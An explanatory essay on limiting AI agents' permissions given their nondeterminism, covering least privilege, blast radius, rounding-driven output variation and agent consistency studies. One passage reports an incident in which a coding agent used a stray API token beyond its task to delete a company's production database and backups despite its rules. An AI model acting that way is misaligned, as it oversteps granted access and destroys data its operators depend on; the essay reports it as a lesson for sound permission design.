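# Designing agent permissions against worst-case behaviour of nondeterministic models

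## What an agent's permissions are, and what planning for the worst case means

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result before it chooses again. Companies use agents to write code, search records and deal with customers. An agent that makes a mistake about a refund may pay out the money, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

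An agent's permissions are the actions, each on a particular resource, that the surrounding systems will carry out if the agent asks for them. Most of the ideas here are old, because people have had to decide what programs and employees may do for as long as they have shared computers. Agents add a difficulty because they are nondeterministic, meaning they can give different outputs for what the user sees as the same input. Replacing the model behind an agent can change its behaviour again. Agents' permissions have also grown. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, by May 2026 Anthropic was routinely giving its Claude models enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, an idea it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

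### One refund ticket, step by step

A retailer might have a customer-support agent that handles 200 refund tickets a day, or 73,000 a year. The agent can look up orders, email customers and issue refunds from an account holding $2 million. Each ticket starts a new run, which is one attempt at one task, from the first input until the agent stops. In one ticket, a customer might write that a kettle arrived cracked and ask for the money back.

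1. **Input.** The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text: the retailer's instructions, a description of each tool, and the customer's message.
2. **Model output.** The model generates text in response. This may be a final reply, or it may be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments. Here it is a call to the lookup tool with the customer's order number.
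3. **Parsing.** The harness extracts the tool's name and the arguments from the output.
4. **Execution.** The harness sends the query to the order database.
5. **Result.** The database returns the order record, and the harness appends it to everything that came before.
6. **Next input.** The longer text goes back to the model, which may now output a refund call, and after that an email. The loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call in it.

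The whole sequence of outputs, calls and results is the run's trajectory, and it can be long. Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way, and that a model could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

A permission takes effect at step 4. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own"; it emits a request, and other software determines what happens next. If the model outputs a refund call for $50,000, the money moves only after the harness forwards the call and the payment system accepts it, and either can reject the call.

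Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put the loop into a compact notation, and they too use a support agent with refund tools as their example:

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

$S_r$ is the state at round $r$: the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved material such as the refund policy, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world, including the order database and the clock. $Y_r$ is the text the model generates, $A_r$ is the action the harness parses from it, and $O_r$ is the observation that comes back. Much of the variation between runs enters at $Y_r$. Given the same customer message, one run may ask a clarifying question, another may check the account first, and a third may recommend passing the case to a human. The permission check comes later, between $A_r$ and $O_r$. If the systems permit the action, $O_r$ is its result. If they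 don't, $O_r$ is a refusal, the refund account is unchanged, and the model can try something else.

The retailer's own code runs most tools, but Anthropic runs a few, such as web search, on its own servers. For those, the retailer normally sees the request and the result together, after the call has run, so a check in its harness would come too late. The retailer's main control over these tools is whether to switch them on.

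*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request through a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, transmit or act on information. For the support agent, it seems right to treat reads as permissions too, along with dangerous actions like refunds, because a lookup tool that returns any customer's order gives the agent something to leak.

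### What the agent is told, what it tends to do, what it is able to do

An instruction in an agent's prompt is different from a permission, although people often say an agent "isn't allowed" to do something when they have only written a sentence in its prompt. The instruction matters, but treating it as a permission causes much confusion about agent security.

The agent is *told* what to do in its input, for example "never refund more than the purchase price". What it *tends* to do is a matter of frequency, such as how often a refund exceeds the purchase price over many runs. The retailer can estimate that frequency only by running the agent and counting, and the result depends on the training, the instructions and the tickets that come in. What the agent is *able* to do depends on the payment system. If that system pays any amount the agent requests, the agent is able to refund more than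 the purchase price, even if its prompt forbids this and it has never done so.

Anthropic makes the same distinction for its own products. System prompts, training and classifiers (separate models that flag suspicious activity) shape what an agent tends to do. Sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, programs and network addresses within reach, determine what it is able to do. One product can use both, and they may not cover the same tools. Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, adds a message to the model's input that describes the file permissions and network access. A separate sandbox enforces those limits, but only for the shell command tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so someone who read only the prompt could easily misjudge what the sandbox restricts.

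An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, shows that an agent can be able to do things well outside its instructions. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had hit a credentials problem during a routine task, found an API token (a string that software uses in place of a password) elsewhere in the system, and used it to send the deletion command, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the token was created for a limited function but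 Railway accepted it for much more, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

The agent had written safety rules, and when asked afterwards to explain itself, it listed the ones it had broken. That "confession" got most of the attention, but it is probably the least informative part of the story, because it is just more model output, produced on request. The rest is Crane's account, and he had good reason to stress his suppliers' failings. But the lesson about permissions depends on very little of the detail. As Crane wrote, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and the token authorised the call regardless of what led the model to output it.

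So the PocketOS agent in effect had permission to delete the database, although nobody meant to grant it. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may take a particular action. A valid token provides authentication, but by Crane's account no system checked whether a token meant for a narrow purpose should be able to erase a volume. An operator who wants to know what an agent can do therefore has to count every credential it can reach, including those not on its list of tools.

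### Least privilege, and the programs it was written for

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) distinguished preventing mistakes from providing protection. They noted that many machines of their day had features to stop users from doing damage by accident. Such features are useful, they wrote, but if a user can deliberately bypass them they "have little value in providing protection". An instruction in a prompt is this kind of feature, because it makes accidental damage less likely but leaves the agent able to cause it.

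Saltzer and Schroeder, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were concerned with computers shared by many people with different authority. One of their examples resembles a support desk. An airline's human reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline may withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. The airline doesn't have to suspect him of anything to do this, because his job doesn't require the list.

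Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that when somebody misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit because fewer hold it.

Least privilege determines how much access to grant, and two companion principles help enforce that limit. One is *fail-safe defaults*, which means that access is denied unless it has been explicitly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the retailer lists what the support agent may do and forgets order lookups, tickets stall and somebody fixes the list that morning. If the retailer instead lists what the agent may *not* do and forgets refunds to a card that was never used for a purchase, tickets move as usual. Saltzer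 and Schroeder observed that this kind of failure may go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use doesn't include attempts at improper access.

*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. For the support agent, the system checks every refund call, even when earlier calls in the same run were fine. Stored approvals also have to lapse when permissions change, so if a manager suspends refunds at noon, the agent can't use an approval that the payment system gave it at nine that morning.

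One can find the least set of permissions for a conventional program by reading its code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Android app, which does a fixed set of jobs. Its developer declares the permissions it wants, and an analyst can check the code to see whether the app's stated function needs each one. An agent has no fixed program to check, because it takes a task in ordinary language and in effect composes a new program each time. The least set therefore changes with the task. A browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in a software project needs access only to that issue and its comment box. If it is next asked to summarise the issue, the least set is different. Reading the model's parameters would not help, because none of them specifies when the agent will take a particular action, such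 as issuing a refund.

This difficulty is real, but the claim is slightly too strong for an agent like the retailer's. Its job hardly changes from ticket to ticket, and anyone can see without reading code that it needs lookups, refunds and email. But nobody can tell in advance what amounts and recipients it will choose, how many times it will call each tool, or in what order. The 1975 principle also applied to users, such as an airline's reservation agent, whose privileges the airline worked out from his job description. Finding the least set of privileges for an AI agent seems closer to this than to inspecting a program's code.

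### Average case and worst case

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. The most damage an agent could do with the permissions it holds, however it behaves, is usually called its blast radius.

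A little notation makes the difference plain. Let $P$ be the set of permissions, $T(P)$ all the trajectories that the surrounding systems would carry out under $P$, and $L(\tau)$ the loss from a trajectory $\tau$. If the agent follows $\tau$ with probability $p(\tau)$, then

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_{\tau \in T(P)} p(\tau)\,L(\tau), \qquad \text{blast radius} = \max_{\tau \in T(P)} L(\tau).$$

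The probabilities appear in the expected loss and drop out of the blast radius. A new model brings a new $p$, so every estimate of expected loss has to start again. The blast radius stays where it was as long as the permissions do. (The operator's *estimate* of it may still turn out to be wrong. PocketOS had a larger $T(P)$ than anyone there seems to have realised.)

The owner of an office building can budget for a lift's electricity using the average load, perhaps two people a trip, because a wrong guess only makes the bill a bit higher. The engineer who chooses the cables uses the heaviest load the car can take, even if a full car is unlikely on any given morning. She doesn't need to predict who will get in, only to know how much the car can hold, and she can reduce that maximum by building a smaller car. Planning for the average case works when errors even out over many trips, but a failure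 that is unacceptable even once calls for planning for the worst case.

For the support agent, average-case design would compare the cost of its usual refund errors with the wages of the people who used to do the work. Worst-case design starts with the $2 million in the account. If the payment system pays any amount specified in a call, the financial blast radius is the whole balance, and a single call could drain it. That sum would cover a day's 200 tickets at $10,000 each, far more than the shop charges for a kettle. The blast radius also includes privacy, since an agent that can look up any order and email any customer can send one customer's details to another.

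The retailer could eliminate the financial part of the worst case by removing the refund tool, but then the agent couldn't give refunds. Anthropic makes a milder version of this point about databases, saying that a company can deploy an agent that only reads a database far more widely than one that writes to the live system. Each permission the retailer removes makes the worst case less harmful, but may also stop some honest tickets from going through. The retailer has to decide how much to let the agent do, even though nobody can predict exactly what it will do.

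## Why the same model can answer the same prompt differently

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it fits after the text so far. Decoding software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Two runs on the same prompt can differ because the software can pick different tokens from the same scores, or because the scores themselves come out slightly different.

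### One choice between a refund and an escalation

Suppose the support agent has looked up the order for the cracked kettle, and the model is about to name the next tool. "Refund" has a score of 2.0, and "escalate", which would pass the ticket to a human, has 1.9. Every other token scores too low to matter. (A real model would usually spell out a tool's name in several tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal note, so the choice would fall at the first token where the two names differ.)

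The software converts scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator can often choose. The exponentials make every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two serious candidates, all that matters is the temperature and the gap between the scores:

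$$p_{\text{refund}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.0-1.9)/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model has a 52.5% chance of choosing "refund" and a 47.5% chance of choosing "escalate". Lowering the temperature to 0.1 multiplies the gap between their raw scores by ten, which changes the chances to 73.1% and 26.9%.

A pseudo-random number generator then produces a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.525 selects "refund" and anything higher selects "escalate". If all 200 of a day's tickets depended on this choice, about 95 would go to a human at temperature 1 and about 54 at temperature 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the variation, but when two scores are this close, the temperature has to be very low to make "escalate" rare. At 0.01, "escalate" would still come up about once in 22,000 draws.

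Operators can also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods can still keep two tokens that are nearly tied. For example, a top-p of 0.9 would keep both "refund" and "escalate" at either temperature.

The obvious next step is to set the temperature to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so most software instead skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, the agent would now refund all 200 tickets.

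### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle it

Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time only if the scores come out the same every time. Each score is the result of a very long series of multiplications and additions, and computers round to a limited number of digits at each step, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and store 1,000, and adding another 4 would leave it at 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would add 8 to 1,000 and store the result, 1,008, as 1,010.

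Real computers keep more digits, but they have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers whose true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

The order of additions can change between two identical requests, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual explanation for this is mostly wrong for language models. That explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs) do thousands of operations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they arrive. However, multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives results that match to the last bit, and the normal computation of a model's scores contains no step that adds results in order of arrival.

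The order of addition depends on how many requests the server processes together. Servers batch requests from many users to make much better use of the hardware. The low-level GPU routines, called kernels, divide the work according to the batch size. With a large batch, each GPU core can do whole sums by itself. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, spreads them over several cores and combines the partial totals. Both methods are valid, but they round differently. The retailer's ticket might share a batch with three other requests at six in the morning and forty at noon, and the scores for "refund" and "escalate" could differ slightly between the two.

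Such a server is deterministic in one sense, because the same complete set of requests would produce the same outputs. But the retailer sees only its own request and has no control over other people's traffic. The effect can also occur on servers that use processors other than GPUs.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

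Both birthplaces are correct, so the first divergence was harmless, and a count of distinct texts does not measure how many differed in meaning. An agent's runs could just as easily diverge at a choice between two tools, and small differences can then grow over the rest of the run.

The same post describes a fix, which is to rewrite the kernels to be *batch-invariant*, meaning that they add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

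### How far rounding can move an answer

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how hardware and batch size affect a model's results. They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of which were reasoning models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They ran each model on five sets of mathematics and programming problems with greedy decoding, and repeated the tests in 12 runtime configurations: two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

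They also compared three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 uses only 7 of them for the digits, while FP16 uses 10. FP32 uses 32 bits, 23 of them for the digits. BF16, a common choice for running models, is the least precise of the three.

The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. Across the 12 configurations, the standard deviation of its accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. However, the AIME set has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a much larger set, its standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

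In BF16, over 90% of this model's MATH500 answers diverged somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The scores changed far less often, so most of those differences evidently had little effect on the total marks. That is only partly reassuring for an agent, because a run can reach the right refund through different tool calls, some of which may touch records it didn't need to open.

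In one example from the study, two answers diverged where the model chose between "know" and "have". In one configuration, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding picked "know". In another, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so it picked "have". Yuan and colleagues found that the two leading tokens were often nearly tied in reasoning models. These models also write much longer answers, so there are more points where a small shift in probabilities can change which token is picked.

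In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities directly, without waiting for a token to change. They ran four models on four types of GPU, one GPU at a time, with each test question in a batch with other questions. They repeated this 50 times per setting and recorded how far the probability of each leading token moved. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Most of the tokens counted had probabilities near 0, so the 0.01% figure makes the variation look a little smaller than it is.

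The softmax formula explains this pattern. When there are two candidates, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the probability by about

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta}{T}.$$

At $p = 0.525$ and a temperature of 1, the multiplier is about 0.25. At $p = 0.99$ it is about 0.01, so the same rounding difference has a twenty-fifth of the effect. An agent that is almost certain to look up the order first will keep doing so at any server load, while one that is about equally likely to choose a refund or an escalation may switch between them as the load changes.

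Rounding also matters when the temperature is above 0, because it shifts the odds whenever the model draws between tokens with similar probabilities. Fu and colleagues think the impact on generated text can be substantial, but I expect it to be minor compared with the effect of the random draw itself.

A shift of 5 points, the largest observed, would raise the retailer's expected escalations from 95 a day to 105, whereas random sampling already often leads the model to escalate one ticket and not another that is nearly identical.

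Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, although they measured it differently, by comparing GPU counts at each batch size. Both groups also attribute the variation to the scheduling of parallel operations, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. This dispute about the cause doesn't affect the measurements. None of the studies covers the largest commercial models, whose providers don't let outsiders change the batch size or the number format.

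### What it costs to make a model repeat itself

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot always divide each sum in the fastest way. Thinking Machines Lab timed its own kernels on a single GPU running Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman test. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one kernel. The lab attributes much of the slowdown to code that had not yet been optimised.

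LMSYS soon built on this work. Its *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular program for serving models on one's own hardware. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) later reported in *LLM-42* that, when every request had to be deterministic, SGLang running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than in its normal mode.

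The slowdown is worse when only a few requests need determinism, because all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels. With 11 ordinary requests, the server generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the rate for the whole batch fell by 56%, to about 415.

LLM-42 avoids most of this by checking the output after generating it. The server generates a few dozen tokens with the ordinary fast kernels. The same model then processes those tokens again in a block of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If the two passes agree, the server releases the tokens to the user. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, uses the checking pass's token at that position, discards the rest and continues from there. Only requests marked as deterministic are checked, and when one of 11 requests was marked, the server still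 generated 911 tokens per second.

Rounding differences are rare enough for this to work. More than half of the requests in one test needed no correction. In the worst of the main tests, where the inputs were long and every request was deterministic, the server regenerated about 11% of the tokens. Gond and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, so the savings on a large one are uncertain.

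Another option is higher precision, which makes differences rarer but doesn't rule them out. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 uses twice the memory of BF16 and takes twice as long to run. They also built a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

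### What a seed, a pinned version and batch-invariant code guarantee

A retailer that wants its agent to give the same answer to the same prompt has three main tools, and they work much better when the model runs on the retailer's own servers than on a hosted service.

| Tool | On the retailer's own servers | On a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed (the starting value for the random number generator) | The same random draws, if the sampling code ties them to the seed whatever the batch | Often best effort, where the provider offers a seed at all |
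| Pinned model version | The same weights, because the retailer holds the files | The same weights if the provider keeps to its word, but perhaps on different hardware or serving software |
| Batch-invariant code | The same scores at any load, on the same hardware and software | Nothing, unless the provider installs it |

A seed fixes the random draws, but rounding can still change the model's scores. Suppose the seed produces the number 0.5245. If "refund" has a probability of 52.5%, the draw falls below it and the agent issues a refund. If rounding has lowered the probability to 52.4%, the same seed produces an escalation. The draws can also vary despite the seed, because the standard sampling function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, can give different results when the batch changes. SGLang replaced that function with one that computes the randomness directly from the seed.

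Pinning a model version also guarantees less than it may seem to. Yuan and colleagues used the same weights for each model in all 12 configurations, and the answers still diverged. The pin lasts only until somebody replaces the model.

With all three in place on one unchanged system, the model is guaranteed to repeat its output. Hydari and Iqbal argue this in steps. The same text produces the same scores, the same scores and the same draw produce the same token, and adding that token leaves the two runs with the same text again. This requires the two runs to start with identical text. If the order database has changed since yesterday, or the prompt contains today's date, the retailer is giving the model a different input.

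### Repeatable and foreseeable

Suppose the retailer gets all of this right and runs the agent at temperature 0. Each possible input now has exactly one output. The retailer still has to run the model to find out that output, and it can't do so for tickets nobody has written yet.

The customer whose kettle "arrived cracked" gets a refund every time the retailer replays the ticket. Another customer writes that hers "was broken when I opened the box". This different wording may produce scores of 1.9 for "refund" and 2.0 for "escalate", in which case her ticket goes to a human every time. Testing can't cover all such wordings. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

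Testing is still useful because similar tickets mostly get similar treatment. A trial on last month's tickets is a fair guide to how the agent will handle ordinary tickets, but a poor guide to how it will handle strange ones or ones written to mislead it. Determinism may even help a fraudster. If a message gets an undeserved refund from a randomly sampling agent one time in fifty, the sender has to keep trying, but if it works once on a deterministic agent, it will work again whenever the rest of the input is the same.

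Repeatability is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the harness kept the full input and every tool result, the retailer can replay a bad refund to look for the cause, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for this purpose. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't prevent the loss, because there may still be some message to which the model's one fixed response is a refund call for the whole $2 million.

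## How small differences grow into different actions

A changed token in a chatbot's answer may alter only the wording. In an agent, the changed token may be part of a tool call, which then returns a different result. That result stays in the input to every later step.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle has given her order number, and the ticket also shows her email address. The lookup tool accepts either. The model's next token is "order" in run A and "email" in run B, and both are sensible ways to start.

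| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup call | By order number | By email address |
| Result | One record: a kettle, $45, delivered on Monday | Three records: the kettle, a toaster from last year, and a replacement kettle that a colleague sent yesterday |
| Next call | Refund $45 | Escalate to a human |
| Outcome | The customer has a refund and a new kettle | A human asks her whether she still wants the refund |

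In the notation of the agent loop, the two outputs $Y_1$ differ by a few tokens, but the two observations $O_1$ differ by two whole records. Those records become part of $S_2$, from which the model computes all its later scores. After that, a fixed seed or batch-invariant code can't make the runs match again, because their inputs are different. Run A broke no rule. Its input contained neither the replacement nor any reason to look for one.

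Runs can also rejoin. If nobody had sent a replacement, both would probably have ended in a $45 refund.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a real pair of runs that diverged in much the same way, at temperature 0. In both, the open model Qwen3-32B was asked to change a component of Django, a popular web framework. The runs began with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, the first continued "Let me search" and the second "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the file. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. The difference in wording led directly to a different first tool call, but one pair of runs can't prove that it caused the failure, since the first run had plenty of later chances to go wrong.

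### How departures add up over a long run

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of leaving its usual path, whatever happened before. The chance that it leaves the path at least once in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

for a run of 50 steps. A refund ticket that takes four steps would depart 3.9% of the time, or on about 8 of the day's 200 tickets.

Many agents run for much longer than that. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult programming tasks in October 2026. The median run took 33 steps with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 160 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If each step had a 1% chance of a departure, the chance of at least one would be 28% over 33 steps and 80% over 160.

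These figures only illustrate how a small rate compounds. They assume that every step carries the same risk and that the steps are independent, and there is good evidence against both assumptions, at least for failures. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked jobs on simulated web services. The models' completion rate on the 20-job chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the separate jobs. This may be partly because few of the jobs really depended on earlier ones, so an efficient run could skip some of the work.

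Variation also tends to cluster on particular tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in repeated runs of 50 tasks, the median standard deviation of a task's score was 0.007 across all tasks but 0.350 among those whose scores varied. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed every time. An average risk of 1% a step may therefore come from many steps with almost no risk and a few where two actions are almost equally likely, such as "refund" and "escalate". In that case, a longer run is more likely to diverge only if it contains more of these close choices.

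### Causes outside the model

An agent can act differently even if its model always gives the same output for the same text, because the text depends on other systems. Hydari and Iqbal list several sources of such changes, all of which could affect a refund ticket:

- Live data: the order database shows the replacement kettle only after somebody has entered it, so the same lookup can return different records at nine and at noon.
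- Clocks: a ticket handled just before midnight may fall on the last day for returns, and the same ticket a few minutes later may be too late.
- Timeouts: if the database is slow, the harness may give the model an error in place of the order record, and the model may ask the customer for a number she has already supplied.
- Retries: if the payment system pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the harness or the model may send the call again, and the customer may get paid twice.
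- Memory: some agents keep notes from earlier tickets, so the order in which tickets arrive can affect what the model reads.
- Retrieved documents: a search for the refund policy may bring up a different version after somebody updates the files.

A random seed controls none of these. The retailer can keep them fixed in a test by using a snapshot of the database and recorded tool results, but the test then measures only the variation that comes from the model. Live tickets will also include variation from the other sources.

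### One success in five tries, or five out of five

To find out how much a benchmark score depends on luck, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, at both temperature 0 and the temperature its developers suggest, which made 12 combinations. They tried each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times with every combination, for a total of 60,000 runs. The tasks come from real issues reported in software projects, and automated tests check whether each run solved its task.

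The best and worst of each combination's ten passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Someone who runs the benchmark once could easily mistake a lucky pass for a better agent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting one of 1 point takes about 36.

Runs usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56. Scores still varied at temperature 0. In the other harness, R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks.

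Temperature 0 also made one agent much worse. In the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both of its settings. An operator who chooses temperature 0 for consistency could get an agent that fails more often and still varies.

Two measures describe this variation better than a single score. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ do. For a whole benchmark, both are averages over its tasks. If an experimenter runs one task $m$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed, the estimates for that task are

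$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

The symbol $\binom{m}{k}$ stands for the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. Suppose the retailer replays the kettle ticket ten times and the agent handles it correctly in seven. Its pass@1 is 70%. Any five of the ten runs must include a correct one, because only three were wrong, so pass@5 is 100%. But only 21 of the 252 possible sets of five consist entirely of correct runs, so pass^5 is 8.3%.

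At its suggested temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on one try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the last two figures would be 87.9% and 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, while its results on the rest vary by chance. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, had a smaller spread in the simpler harness, where it solved 63.5% of the tasks on one try, 76.2% at least once in five, and 49.1% all five times.

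A high pass@k is useful to a team that can test its agent's code before using it, because the team can keep the attempt that works and discard the rest. The support agent can't discard its first attempt if that attempt sends the money. Neither measure distinguishes a harmless failure from one that pays the wrong person.

### Same tools, different arguments

Two studies examined the steps agents took before answering. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) did 8,000 runs, with four models each attempting 200 questions ten times. The questions required facts from several documents, and the agents could search, retrieve a document or give a final answer. The average number of distinct action sequences in ten runs on the same question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions,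 compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

When an agent used at most two sequences on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time. With four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. Much of this gap arises because hard questions make agents both less consistent and more often wrong. After adjusting for difficulty, Mehta found that the link between consistency and accuracy was weaker for three of the models and absent for Claude.

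Disagreement between runs can still be a useful warning. For three of the four models, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88%, although it left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The retailer could similarly have the model decide each refund three times and pass the ticket to a human if the decisions differ. That wouldn't catch every error, because on 5.5% to 10% of the questions the agents followed only one or two paths and still mostly reached the wrong answer.

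Mehta's agents could only read. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) included simulated tools for sending emails and creating calendar events. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs at temperature 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity across repeated runs averaged 0.87 for the tool sequences and 0.69 for the arguments. About 60% of the first differences occurred in the first two steps. Arguments varied most when the request was vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow".

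Yagubyan concludes that variation in the arguments agents pass to tools is harmless. Agents that called tools in a stable order completed 90.2% of their tasks correctly, compared with 61.2% for the others, while the consistency of their arguments was almost uncorrelated with success. The conclusion is plausible for many arguments, since searches for "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact.

But the test measured whether the agent completed the task, not whether it caused harm. Its marking scheme checked that the agent had called the required tools, that key arguments matched a pattern, and that the final reply had the expected content. As described, it didn't penalise sending an extra email to the wrong person. The tools were also simulated, so mistakes couldn't lose anyone real money.

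The argument score also doesn't reflect how much two values differ. It divides the number of argument values that two calls share by the number of distinct values across both calls. Two refund calls for the same order, one for $45 and one for $450, share the order number but not the amount, so they score one third. Calls for $45.00 and $45.01 also score one third. The tool-sequence score is a perfect 1 in both cases, so a retailer that monitored only the sequence of tools would miss the extra $405.

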